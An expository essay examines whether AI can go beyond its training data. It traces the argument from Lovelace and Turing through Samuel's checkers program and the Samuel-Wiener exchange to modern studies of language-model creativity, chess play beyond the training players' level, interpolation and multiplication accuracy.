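# Can AI go beyond what it has already done? The repetition argument and the record of predictions about AI's limits

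## What the argument claims, and how AI systems learn

The repetition argument is that an AI system learns only from past output, human or its own, and so can never go beyond it. The argument is nearly as old as the idea of a programmable computer, since Ada Lovelace made a related remark in 1843. Today people apply it mostly to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models learn from enormous collections of text and then produce their own.

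Mind Matters (2025), a website on natural and artificial intelligence, states the popular form of the argument: AI "cannot originate. It can only borrow." *Why AI can't take over creative writing*, from the University of British Columbia, likens text generation to "plagiarism, one word at a time". In *Chinese philosophy exposes the limits of AI creativity*, the philosopher Davide Andrea Zappulli argues that machines can recombine old ideas but that real creativity belongs only to living bodies that interact with the world. *Photons = Tokens* (2026), a paper on the physics and economics of AI, gives a statistical version, in which language models "recombine and interpolate within the support of what they have observed". The support is the range of cases that the training data covers.

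As premises and a conclusion, the argument runs like this:

1. An AI system learns only from a record of past output, whether people or the system produced it.
2. Learning reproduces that record.
3. Therefore the system's future output stays inside the record.

The conclusion follows if the argument's key words keep the same meaning throughout. "Only" excludes every other source of information, such as the result of a game or a laboratory test. "Reproduces" could mean copying sentences or copying the habits of thought behind them, and a student who has picked up a chemist's habits of thought can write about molecules the chemist never considered. "Inside the record" could mean inside the set of existing sentences, the set of ideas they express, or the set of everything that follows from those ideas. To check whether the argument uses these words consistently, we need to know what AI systems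 learn from and what the learning consists of.

### How a language model learns

Developers train a language model in stages, and the longest is next-token prediction. A token is a word or part of a word. Given the beginning of a text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, write the probability of a whole text as the product of these steps:

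P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

Training adjusts the model to minimize the sum of −log P over the tokens that actually came next. A model with only this training is called a base model.

*Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, an If Anyone Builds It web page that accompanies a book on AI risk, works through one training step. A medical report describes a patient with confusion and tremors and continues: "Serum ammonia levels were found to be". The model gives "elevated" a probability of 70 per cent, "normal" 20 per cent, and other words the remaining 10 per cent. The report's next word is "normal". With natural logarithms, the penalty is −ln 0.20, or about 1.61. If the word had been "elevated", the penalty would have been about 0.36. The training program then adjusts each of the model's parameters, the numbers inside it that can be changed,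 very slightly in the direction that makes "normal" more probable in that context. If the probability rises to 21 per cent, the penalty falls to about 1.56. Developers repeat this step on a vast scale. Qwen3, a widely used open model, was trained on 36 trillion tokens, according to *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026).

Only the parameters remain after training. The language technologist Mika Hämäläinen, writing for Metropolia, a Finnish university of applied sciences, says he often meets the belief that a model fetches its answers from a database. He points out that by default it has no database to fetch from. Older programs did something close to lookup. An n-gram program finds the word that most often followed the last two or three words in its collection of text, and adds that word. The article from UBC compares choosing a likely word to "selecting text with a similar context and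 using its next word". This describes an n-gram program exactly, but it is only an analogy for a large model, because most contexts longer than a few lines occur nowhere in the training text. The model has no matching passage to take the next word from, so it has to compute probabilities for the next word instead.

The computer turns these probabilities into text by sampling. It draws a token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and starts again. A setting called temperature (T) controls how often unlikely tokens are drawn, by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. If the leftover 10 per cent in the ammonia example is spread evenly over ten words, a temperature of 0.5 raises "elevated" from 70 to about 92 per cent and reduces the ten words' combined share to almost nothing. A temperature of 2 lowers "elevated" to about 37 per cent and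 raises the ten words' combined share to about 44 per cent. According to Hämäläinen, going further produces extremely bland text at low temperatures and gibberish at high ones.

Reinforcement learning uses the results of a system's own attempts instead of examples. Each attempt receives a reward that measures how well it went, and training makes attempts with high rewards more likely to be repeated. For example, if a model answers 17 × 24 eight times and gets the correct answer, 408, three times, those three answers receive a reward, the other five receive nothing, and training makes 408 more probable. *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on training open language models, introduced this procedure under the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It gives a fixed reward to an answer that an automatic check marks correct and zero to any other. The formula in *The Hitchhiker's Guide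 to Agentic AI* (2026) also subtracts a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually the one that training began with. So the procedure starts from the probabilities that imitation produced, and the penalty discourages moving away from them.

The check in that example is a verifier, which is anything that separates good output from bad without relying on the generator's own preferences. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists several: unit tests for code, proof checkers such as Lean for mathematics, database lookup for facts, and the final result for games. Bad output can pass some verifiers more easily than others. For example, if a sorting program is tested only on the input 3, 1, 2, a program that always prints 1, 2, 3 will pass.

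*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, found that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training. Describing AI only in terms of next-token prediction therefore leaves out a good part of how current systems learn. It is an open question whether marks from a verifier belong to the "record of past output" in the first premise.

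Synthetic data is training data that a model produces, rather than people or measurement. For example, one model might be given an encyclopaedia article about the Nile and write fifty questions with worked answers, which are then used to train a second model. *It's All Training* (2026) describes SYNTH, an open collection for initial training that contains only synthetic text. The paper compares two models of 600 million parameters, one trained on SYNTH and the other on ordinary web text. The web-text model gave no valid answers without further training, and even with it trailed the SYNTH model by double digits. The pipelines that produce synthetic text still use human writing, and the paper describes Wikipedia as an integral part of them.

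### Three senses of "new"

A string of words is new if nobody has written it before. An idea can be new to the person or system that arrives at it, or new to the world. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden calls the first kind psychological creativity and the second historical creativity. Psychological creativity means coming up with a surprising, valuable idea that is new to whoever has it, even if many people had it earlier. Historical creativity means that, as far as anyone knows, nobody had it earlier. Boden imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and who compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Shakespeare had already made that comparison, so the girl's remark is not historically creative, but unless an adult had given her hints, it would be odd to deny that she was imaginative.

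A language model can easily produce text that nobody has written before. If it has just two reasonable choices at each of sixty tokens, it can produce 2⁶⁰ different passages, about 32,000 times the number of tokens in Qwen3's training text. Nearly all of those passages will be new, but that is very little evidence of new ideas. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) measured how often unusual wording is also creative. They had 26 professional writers go through passages by people and by models, marking whether each expression made sense, fitted its context and struck them as original. When the writers rated the quarter of expressions with the rarest wording, they judged them not creative about 91 per cent of the time. Rarer wording was associated with creativity on average, but about a quarter of the creative expressions had less unusual wording than the average expression.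 One of these was "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers." *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) found that, outside fiction too, texts with original research ideas or solutions to problems need not contain many unusual word sequences.

Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, counts unfamiliar combinations of familiar ideas as one of three ways in which people are creative, and gives the comparison of the atom to the solar system as an example. Saying that an AI system only recombines ideas is therefore different from saying that it is not creative, at least in Boden's vocabulary. The other two ways are exploring an established style of thought and changing its rules. The chemist Friedrich von Kekulé changed the rules when he proposed that benzene is a ring, at a time when chemists took organic molecules to be open strings.

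A speaker can move between the senses of "new" without noticing. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a test that makes the slide easy to see. As *The Einstein test* describes it, developers would train a model only on knowledge from before 1905, hand it the puzzling experimental data of the period, and see whether it arrives at special relativity. Suppose it did. The sentences of its derivation would be new strings and relativity would be new to the system, though physics would have gained nothing. Now take a critic who began with the claim that a model can only return what went into it. Relativity did not go in, so the claim has met a counterexample. But the critic can reply that this is nothing new, since Einstein published it in 1905, and seem to have held the line. In fact the critic has traded "new to the system" for "new to the world". An enthusiast who announces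 that AI has discovered relativity makes the same trade in the other direction. (A hobbyist did try the test. The model produced flashes of relativity and then explained particles "in terms of steam engines and rivers".)

In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, sets a still narrower standard for what counts as new. Zahavy grants that language models find patterns well and are quickly mastering formal proof, and even that a model given Einstein's physical assumptions could plausibly derive general relativity, but denies that a model could have come up with those assumptions. Newton's theory fitted the data of the time almost perfectly, and its one known anomaly was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, so a system that learns by reducing its errors had almost no error to learn from. By this standard, a proof of a famous open conjecture would not count as new in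 the relevant sense. This is fair because Zahavy sets the standard in advance, whereas a critic who adopted it only after seeing the proof would again be shifting the standard.

### Four claims in one wording

People use the language of the repetition argument for at least four claims, and evidence that sinks one of them can leave another afloat.

The claim that "a machine does only what it is told" is about programmers, not training data, and applies to a 1950s chess program as much as to a chatbot. Evidence against it would be a program that does something its author neither spelled out nor could have done, such as beating the author at the game it plays.

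The claim that a model only recombines its training data is harder to pin down. Kimuya and colleagues try to do so by saying that a model cannot do a task if it requires going outside the convex hull of the training data, causal reasoning that the learned correlations do not contain, or information from after the training data ends. The convex hull of a set of points is the region inside a rubber band stretched around them. A model that succeeded at such a task would refute their claim. But it is hard to agree on which tasks qualify, because a convex hull is defined for points with coordinates, and there is no single right way to assign coordinates to texts.

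Their own test used a short circuit with diodes that limit the voltage. A language model wrote scripts to generate measurements, once from basic circuit values and once with the full experimental procedure, and the team compared the results with real readings. The generated numbers obeyed Ohm's law to within about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohm, the size of a computer's rounding error, while the real readings were off by about 6 × 10⁻³ ohm. With the full procedure, the model also put every reading below 0.3 volts, the wrong range for the effect under study. These are real failures, but a physicist without access to the apparatus could not have supplied the true readings either, so they are more useful as evidence about whether a model can fake measurements than about whether it can have ideas.

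*LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) proposes a simpler test, which treats an output as evidence of plagiarism if someone can point to a near-duplicate in the training data, and as evidence of reasoning if nobody can. The test requires training data that outsiders can search, which is why Saakyan and colleagues built their main study on fully open models. It would also count a patchwork of many sources as reasoning. A correct solution to a problem whose method appears nowhere in the data would be better evidence against the claim.

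Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner and a founder of reinforcement learning, holds a more limited version of the argument. In The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, Sutton argues that discovery takes variation, evaluation and selective retention, and that a system which only generates lacks the evaluation. Such a system can produce something new and good by chance, but it can't recognise it. Sutton exempts systems that have a way to check their output, and calls several of them "capable of true creativity and true discovery". A discovery by a model with a proof checker is therefore not evidence against this version. Evidence against it would have to come from a model that reliably picks out its own good ideas with no outside check.

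The claim that a model cannot learn from its own output is about training. It draws on model collapse, the decline that can occur when successive generations of models train on model output. *Self-Replicating Language Models* notes that this can be avoided if real data keeps coming in. *Photons = Tokens* extends the idea to all closed systems, which it predicts will drift towards sameness. The claim would be false if a model trained on material it had produced and then did better on questions it had not seen. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) reports a result of this kind, in which a small model roughly doubled its accuracy on a new exam after training on tasks that it had proposed and that an interpreter, the program that runs code, had labelled. A defender can correctly reply that the interpreter's labels were not the model's own output, but this narrows the claim to models that learn without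 any check.

Another argument is that AI will not do X because it has not done X so far. This argument does not depend on a theory of learning, and people make it about novels, jokes and scientific revolutions. If a system does X, that particular prediction is wrong. Showing that this reasoning is unreliable in general would take a long record of such predictions and a count of how many failed. People who predict that AI will never do X take a greater risk than those who predict that it eventually will, because a "never" with no deadline can be proved wrong at any time but cannot be confirmed.

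## Whether a machine can do more than its programmer told it

The claim that a machine does only what its programmer tells it goes back to the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that the English mathematician Charles Babbage began to design in the 1830s. Nobody finished building it, but it would have taken its instructions from punched cards. According to a University of Oklahoma entry on the engine's 1843 description, its operations were equivalent to the branching and looping of modern programs, so it would have been a programmable computer and not just a calculator.

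Ada Lovelace wrote much of that description. She translated an article on the engine by Luigi Menabrea, an Italian military engineer, and added long notes. In the last one, Note G, she warned readers against exaggerated ideas of the engine's powers, since people tend to overrate a new thing and then, in reaction, underrate it. She wrote in *Notes by the Translator* (1843) that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything". It could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform", and it could follow mathematical analysis but not anticipate any new truths. She did not say that it could do only what we know how to order, although the surrounding sentences suggest this.

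Lovelace still expected that arranging mathematics to suit the engine would show mathematicians their own subject in a new light. She also thought the engine could work on things other than numbers if someone could express the relations between them as operations. If the relations between musical pitches could be expressed this way, the engine might compose pieces "of any degree of complexity or extent". A long piece composed by the engine would almost certainly be one that nobody had written before, so when Lovelace denied that the engine could "originate" anything, she can hardly have meant that it would never produce anything new. More probably she meant that it would not supply the method.

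Electronic computers revived the question a century later. The physicist Douglas Hartree quoted Lovelace in *Calculating Instruments and Machines* (1949) and thought her remark fitted the computers of the day. But he did not think it ruled out a machine that could learn, perhaps through something like a conditioned reflex. He considered it an exciting open question whether anyone could build one.

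### Turing's two replies

Alan Turing answered Lovelace twice in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), and the two answers have very different strengths.

Ada Lovelace wrote that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do. In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), Alan Turing restated this as the claim that a machine can never take us by surprise, and replied that machines often surprised him because he worked out what they would do in a hurry and made mistakes. He thought people who expect no surprises assume that anyone who knows a fact also knows everything that follows from it. In a BBC broadcast the next year, he said that if a program led a machine to do something interesting that we had not anticipated, he would be inclined to say that the machine had originated something.

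Delacroix (2021) objects in *Computing Machinery, Surprise and Originality* that Lovelace never mentioned surprise, and that surprise only occasionally coincides with originality. A rainbow can surprise people without originating anything, and a friend's original theorem may not surprise anyone who knows the friend. Many surprises are trivial because they come from our limited ability to store and process data. Few people know in advance that 7,919 × 6,841 is 54,173,879, but a calculator that displays the answer has not originated it.

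This criticism is right that surprise is not enough to establish originality. If it were, a machine could lose its originality just because a better-informed observer was watching. Turing's reply does refute the more modest claim that programmers already know whatever their programs will produce.

Delacroix's own standard is much more demanding. To originate something, one must interpret people's shared expectations and try to challenge them while remaining intelligible. Delacroix therefore credits origination to the Go experts who saw the importance of a famous move by the program AlphaGo, not to the program. That is a defensible use of the word, but it concerns how an output comes about. A machine could fail this standard and still do a great deal that its programmer had not told it to do.

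Turing's second reply was that people could build a machine that learns. They could write a program to imitate a child's mind rather than an adult's, and then educate it. Turing explained the apparent paradox of a computer changing its fixed rules by saying that learning changes only some of them. He compared those to ordinary laws, which can change while the United States Constitution stays in place.

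The second reply is stronger because it does not depend on anyone being ignorant of how the program works. Suppose two computers run identical copies of a learning program, and one practises against beginners while the other practises against masters. Afterwards they play differently, although the programmer gave both the same instructions. Someone who understood every line of the program would still need to know which games each computer had played to predict its moves, because those moves depend partly on experience.

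### A program that learned checkers

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, built a machine of this kind and described it in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959). Checkers, or draughts, is too large for a computer to play out every possible game. Samuel estimated that this would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices of move, which at three choices per nanosecond would take 10²¹ centuries. The program therefore had to judge unfinished games, which it did with a score:

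score = piece advantage + w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ + … + w₁₆t₁₆

Each t compares the two sides on one feature of the position, such as how freely they can move, and each w is the weight of that feature. Samuel supplied a list of 38 features, and the program used 16 of them at a time. The piece advantage compares the two sides' pieces, counting a king as one and a half ordinary pieces.

To choose a move, the program listed its legal moves, the opponent's replies, its own replies to those, and so on, usually at least three moves deep and sometimes, when captures were pending, as many as twenty. It scored the positions at the end of each line of play and worked backwards, assuming that it would always choose the highest score and the opponent the lowest. Suppose one move allows replies that lead to scores of 6 and −2, while another allows replies that lead to 3 and 1. The first move could lead to the 6,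 but a sensible opponent would choose the −2, so the program plays the second move, where the opponent's best reply leads to a 1.

Looking ahead also gave the program a way to correct its weights. The further ahead it looked, the more its judgement depended on the actual consequences of moves and the less on the score. The program therefore treated the look-ahead score as the better estimate and adjusted the weights to bring the immediate score closer to it. At each turn it compared the score saved on its previous turn with the result of looking ahead from the current position. If the saved score was 2 and the look-ahead now gave 6, the earlier score had probably been too low, so features that had counted in the program's favour needed more weight and those that had counted against it needed less. The program kept a running record of how well each feature's sign matched the sign of these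 errors, and set the weights from that record. If the signs tended to be opposite, it reversed the feature's sign. It also replaced features that contributed little with others from the list.

A score that counted the squares on the board would never need correcting, since that number never changes, but it would be useless for playing checkers. Samuel prevented the program from settling on such a score by keeping the piece advantage in the score and not letting the program alter it.

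The program practised by playing both sides, which Samuel called Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights for the whole game. When Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's weights, so that Alpha's next opponent would be better. After Alpha had lost a number of games, usually three, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero. Samuel meant this to move Alpha away from weights that small changes could not improve.

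In the first 28 games Alpha won 16 and lost 12, and its weights changed erratically, with at least 20 different features holding the largest weight at some point. To steady the learning, Samuel then introduced new features less often and required Alpha to win a majority of games before Beta copied it, among other changes. In the next 28 games Alpha won 18, lost four and drew six, though Samuel warned that the two results were not strictly comparable. After 13 or 14 games of the second series, the program had found that many features had started with the wrong sign.

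Samuel also tested a version that learned by rote, storing positions along with their scores. With about 53,000 stored positions, it played good openings but a poor middle game, and Samuel rated it a better-than-average novice. The version that adjusted its weights played weak, unconventional openings but a good middle game. The rote learner, which fits the repetition argument better, was the one that had trouble once a game moved beyond its stored positions.

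### How well it played

Samuel reported that a computer could learn, in eight or ten hours of play, to play checkers better than the person who programmed it. Wiener writes in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964) that the program beat Samuel fairly consistently for a considerable period. Samuel was not an expert player, however, and he could beat it again after some instruction and practice.

The program did much worse against stronger players than its reputation suggests. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* reprints an account by Jonathan Schaeffer, who worked on Chinook, a much stronger checkers program. In 1962 Samuel's program won a game against Robert Nealey, whom IBM called one of the country's foremost players, although he had not yet won the Connecticut championship. Nealey lost after moving the last piece guarding his back row, though a later blunder by the program would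 have let him draw. In a rematch by post, Nealey won one game and drew five. In 1966 the program played four games each against Walter Hellman, the world champion, and his challenger Derek Oldbury, and lost all eight. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel acknowledged that even a greatly improved version could not outplay the masters.

Samuel is the opponent who matters for Lovelace's remark, because he wrote the program. But the weights it learned are better evidence than a win over him, since a program that couldn't learn might also beat its author just by looking further ahead. Samuel hadn't told the program how much each feature mattered or, in many cases, whether it was good or bad. He described the correct signs and relative weights as "unknown and unspecified". The program worked them out from its games and used them to choose its moves.

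### The exchange in *Science*

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, rejected the popular view that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". His main example was checkers programs that beat their programmers, and he found originality both in their tactics and in the weights behind them. He worried that people could lose control of a machine because it might act too fast for them to understand what it was doing until the damage was done.

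Samuel replied in the same journal that September. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and that, barring malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own, or subsidiary intentions that follow from them under the programmer's rules. In his view, anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion.

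Samuel's denial is surprising because his own program had beaten him, but he knew exactly what he had put into it: the rules of checkers, a list of features, a procedure for changing the weights, and a goal. He noted in his 1959 paper that if the programmer reverses the sign of the piece advantage, the program plays to lose its pieces, and learning only makes it better at losing them. Nothing in the program could lead it to reject that goal. Samuel's denial is correct if "put in" refers to the goal and the method of learning, but his own paper contradicts it if the phrase refers to the weights and the moves they produced.

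Wiener later drew nearly the same distinction. He accepted that the designer had in one sense built the machine's unexpected intelligence into it, but denied that the designer must have foreseen all its new habits. If Samuel had foreseen them, he should have had no trouble beating his own machine. Samuel's point about will does not answer this argument, since a program can find a better move without wanting anything.

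Samuel's denial also doesn't remove Wiener's worry about control. Wiener imagined a bottle factory whose program maximizes production and bankrupts the owner with unsold bottles before the owner realizes that production should have stopped months earlier. The program causes this harm by doing exactly what it was written to do.

Samuel did not think that his denial limited what machines could achieve. In *A.I. Where It Has Been and Where It Is Going*, Samuel (1983) called computers "obedient servants" that will learn if we tell them to and tell them how. He also quoted a paradox from one of his early-1960s papers, that people must be smarter than machines to make machines that appear smarter than people. His checkers program suggests a way to resolve this paradox. To write it, Samuel had to know how to make a player improve, which is a different skill from playing checkers well, and he was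 only a moderate player at the time.

Samuel's list of features did restrict the program. It could change the features' weights and swap features in and out, but it could not generate new ones, and Samuel had found no satisfactory way to make it do so. This was a limit of the design, and later self-play systems learned without such a list. Lovelace's remark, with "only" added, is false of Samuel's program if an order must specify each move or the weights used to choose it, but true if "learn from these games, by this method, to win" counts as an order. In that second sense, the remark is true of every working computer and implies no limit on how well a machine can do what its programmer ordered.

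## What learning to imitate text does and does not confine a model to

Samuel's checkers program could learn from its own games whether a weight helped it win. A base model gets no such feedback, because developers train it only to predict existing text. Where that text is wrong, training pushes the model towards the error. The repetition argument is therefore more plausible for base models than for Samuel's program. The argument's best-known modern versions appeared between 2021 and 2023, when most of what chatbots could do came from imitation.

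### The modern case

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) describe a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, according to probabilities and without any reference to meaning. Their premise is that a language pairs forms with meanings, and that text contains only the forms. Someone who hears "the kettle's on" knows what a kettle is and can guess that the speaker is offering tea, but the training data contains only the words. They argue that when a model's text seems to make sense, the reader is supplying the meaning.

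The claim about meaning does not by itself limit what a model can write. A model that attaches no meaning to its words might still produce a correct proof that nobody had written before, and a proof checker would accept it because the checker examines only the symbols. Only the claim about stitching matters for the repetition argument.

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang developed a version of that claim in *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (2023). He begins with a Xerox photocopier that copied a floor plan and labelled all three rooms 14.13 square metres, although only one was that size. To save space, the machine had stored similar-looking patches of the image only once. Chiang argues that a language model compresses the web in a similarly lossy way, keeping the gist and filling the gaps with plausible guesses, some of them false. In his view, the model resembles a student who has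 understood the material because it rewords its sources, whereas it would look like a search engine if it quoted them exactly.

Chiang concedes that compression can lead to understanding. The best way to compress a million worked sums is to discover the rules of arithmetic and store a calculator, which can then do sums outside the file. But GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, had not learned these rules. It could usually add and subtract two-digit numbers, but with five digits it was right only 10 per cent of the time, apparently because it didn't carry the 1. So Chiang's case depends partly on how well one model had learned, and later models can overturn that part. Chiang also said the compression analogy would stop applying once models produced text as good as the text they learned from.

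Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023) argue in *The False Promise of ChatGPT* that machine learning only describes and predicts, so it can predict that an apple will fall but not explain that it falls because of gravity. They suggest, for example, that a model may well take "John is too stubborn to talk to" to mean that John won't talk to anyone, by analogy with "John ate", though they report no test of this. They think the range of things a model can write is too wide rather than too narrow, because a model can learn that the earth is flat as easily as that it is round, and on this view its problem is choosing well among them.

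### Every text is possible, but most are very unlikely

The mathematics of language models also makes choice the main difficulty. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, z. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_V))

A language model uses an exponential to turn its score for each token into a probability. The exponential of any finite number is greater than zero, so every token has some chance of coming next. The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is also greater than zero. A model therefore gives some probability to every text short enough for it to write, including correct proofs that nobody has found. In practice, rounding and settings that discard unlikely tokens rule some texts out, but these are choices about how to run the model.

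A language model gives every text some probability, which refutes the claim that it cannot possibly produce anything outside its training data. But a program that picks tokens blindly does the same, so the size of the probability matters. Modest improvements at each token can lead a model to routinely write a text it would almost never have written before. Suppose a proof is 1,000 tokens long. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 90 per cent, it will write that proof about twice in 10⁴⁶ attempts. At 99 per cent it will succeed about once in 23,000 attempts, and at 99.9 per cent more than a third of the time. There are usually many ways to write the same proof, so the chance of getting one of them is higher than these figures suggest.

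### A chess model that outplayed its teachers

Lowering the sampling temperature can make good output more likely, because the model then favours its most probable choices. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested whether this could make an imitator better than everyone it imitates. They trained models of 50 million parameters to predict the next character in records of human chess games from the site Lichess, using only games by players below a maximum rating. The records contained the moves and the result, but not the board, the players' ratings or the rules.

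Zhang and colleagues then rated the models by playing them against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three of its weaker settings. At a temperature of 0.001, the model trained on players rated up to 1000 reached about 1450 to 1500. This is a large improvement, since on the usual rating scale a player with a 450-point advantage scores about 93 per cent against the weaker opponent. The model trained on players rated up to 1300 reached about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

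This happens because a low temperature works like a vote. Suppose there are three players, one expert in openings, one in middle games and one in endgames. Each always finds the good move in their own phase and otherwise picks at random from four moves, only one of which is good. In an opening, the expert always plays the good move and the other two play it a quarter of the time, so it makes up half of the opening moves in the training data, while each bad move makes up a sixth. The same holds in the other phases.

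If the three phases are equally common, each player finds the good move half the time, and so does a model that copies the data exactly. But a model with a temperature near zero almost always plays the most common move, which here is the good one. It therefore plays well in every phase, which none of the players it learned from could do.

The effect depends on players making different mistakes. Suppose that outside their own phase the players all choose the same tempting bad move. That move then makes up two thirds of the data, so a low-temperature model plays it every time and is always wrong, even though each player is right a third of the time.

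Zhang and colleagues suspect that a lack of variety explains the failure at 1500. Higher-rated players chose from a narrower range of moves, though this could be measured only in positions that occurred often, which leaves out most of the middle game. They suggest that players rated 1000 play roughly like players rated 1500 who make extra random mistakes, which a vote can remove. A vote cannot close the gap between 1500 and 2000 because that gap does not consist of random mistakes.

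They also proved that, in their simplified setting, a model that samples at the ordinary temperature cannot beat its best teacher, because it reproduces the average of the teachers and an average cannot exceed the highest value in it. This supports the repetition argument's premise that learning reproduces the record. The conclusion still doesn't follow, because people can use the reproduction in a way that gives better results than any contributor achieved.

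But voting only selects among moves that people already play. Zhang and colleagues say their results are not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not devise. Critics are wrong to claim that imitation can never exceed the best individual, but this experiment doesn't refute the narrower claim that imitation can't discover a move no player would consider.

### Why "interpolation" is a poor description

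Critics often say that models interpolate, meaning they fill in gaps between examples they have seen. Chiang uses the word to describe what ChatGPT does when it writes about losing a sock in the dryer in the style of the Declaration of Independence. Kimuya and colleagues stated the idea geometrically, placing the limit of a model's abilities at the convex hull of its training data.

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) uses the same geometric definition, in which a new example is interpolation if it falls inside the hull and extrapolation if it falls outside. With a single measurement, such as height, a new person is inside the hull unless they are taller or shorter than everyone in the data. With many measurements, a person can be ordinary in each one and still fall outside the hull because some combination of them is more extreme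 than anyone else's, and each added measurement creates more combinations that could be extreme.

For points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, a new point is likely to be inside the hull of the earlier points only if there are more than roughly 2^(d/2)/d of them. In 100 dimensions that is about 11 trillion points. A standard photograph in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, has 150,528 dimensions, one for each colour value of each pixel.

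The problem remains when a network first reduces images to a more useful form. Balestriero and colleagues took the 512 numbers that a trained network produced for each ImageNet photograph and kept a random selection of them. With 10 numbers, 90 per cent of the test photographs were inside the hull of a million training photographs. With 20 it was 26 per cent, and with 30 it was 1 per cent. If models could not work outside the hull, they would fail at almost everything they now do well, including labelling new photographs.

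These experiments used images, but the geometry applies equally to text represented as long lists of numbers. The geometry does not show that models can go arbitrarily far from their data. *Over-parameterization* (2022) describes the extrapolation in image classification as "significant yet limited". *Into the danger zone* (2026) proves that, for certain functions of very many variables, learning from one region can give reliable answers in a larger region that meets a precise condition. How far a model can go depends on what it is learning and in which direction the new cases differ from the old.

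A defender of the repetition argument can also reasonably say that "interpolation" was always meant loosely, as handling cases like those in the data. But the defender must then say what "like" means, and the best evidence for the argument comes from researchers who have specified this.

### Multiplication and the evidence for rote learning

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) studied problems that people solve by combining simple steps: multiplication, logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and a task of choosing numbers from a list. They could make each problem larger without changing the method for solving it. A person who has learned long multiplication can multiply numbers of any length, while someone who has memorized answers will struggle as the numbers grow.

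GPT-4 got 59 per cent of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right, and its accuracy fell towards zero on larger ones. To rule out a lack of training as the cause, Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication questions with answers. It became almost perfect on problems of the sizes it had been trained on and failed on larger ones. The result was the same when they trained it on written-out working, and when they spent $50,000 continuing to train it on questions and answers long after its accuracy had stopped improving.

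The model's correct answers also looked more like memorisation than calculation. It was more likely to get a problem right if parts of the calculation had appeared in its training data. On four-digit by two-digit problems, a size it was not trained on, 82.3 per cent of its correct answers came with at least one mistake in the working.

Dziri and colleagues added a mathematical argument that long problems would remain difficult. If a model gets each step wrong with probability ε and never recovers from a mistake, it completes n steps correctly with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a 1 per cent error rate, it completes 100 steps correctly 37 per cent of the time and 500 steps less than 1 per cent of the time. In a fuller version, the model recovers from a mistake with probability at most c at each step, and its accuracy on very long problems cannot exceed c/(c + ε).

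The weak point in this argument is Dziri and colleagues' assumption that c is much smaller than ε, which is reasonable if only luck can repair a mistake. With ε at 1 per cent and c at 0.1 per cent, accuracy on long problems is at most 9 per cent. But a model can also reread its working and correct mistakes. If that raises c to 20 per cent, with ε unchanged, the limit becomes 95 per cent.

Later models did much better at multiplication, mostly by writing out long chains of reasoning. In AIhub's *why chatgpt struggles with math* (2024), the computer scientist Yuntian Deng reported that GPT-4o struggled with four-digit numbers, while OpenAI's reasoning model o1 began to struggle only beyond nine digits. In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) tested newer models on numbers with up to 15 significant digits. Their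 score is roughly the share of digits that a model gets right before its first error. GPT-5 scored 99.5 per cent on multiplication with its longest reasoning but 30.9 per cent with minimal reasoning, which means it got only the first four or five digits right. Kreitner and colleagues told the models not to use calculators but could not check whether they had.

*LLM Mental Math* (sanand0, 2025) informally tested models on seven multiplications, five times each. In a June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right, including the product of two nine-digit numbers. The questions had not changed since 2025, so the answers could have entered the training data. Kreitner and colleagues avoided this problem by using random numbers.

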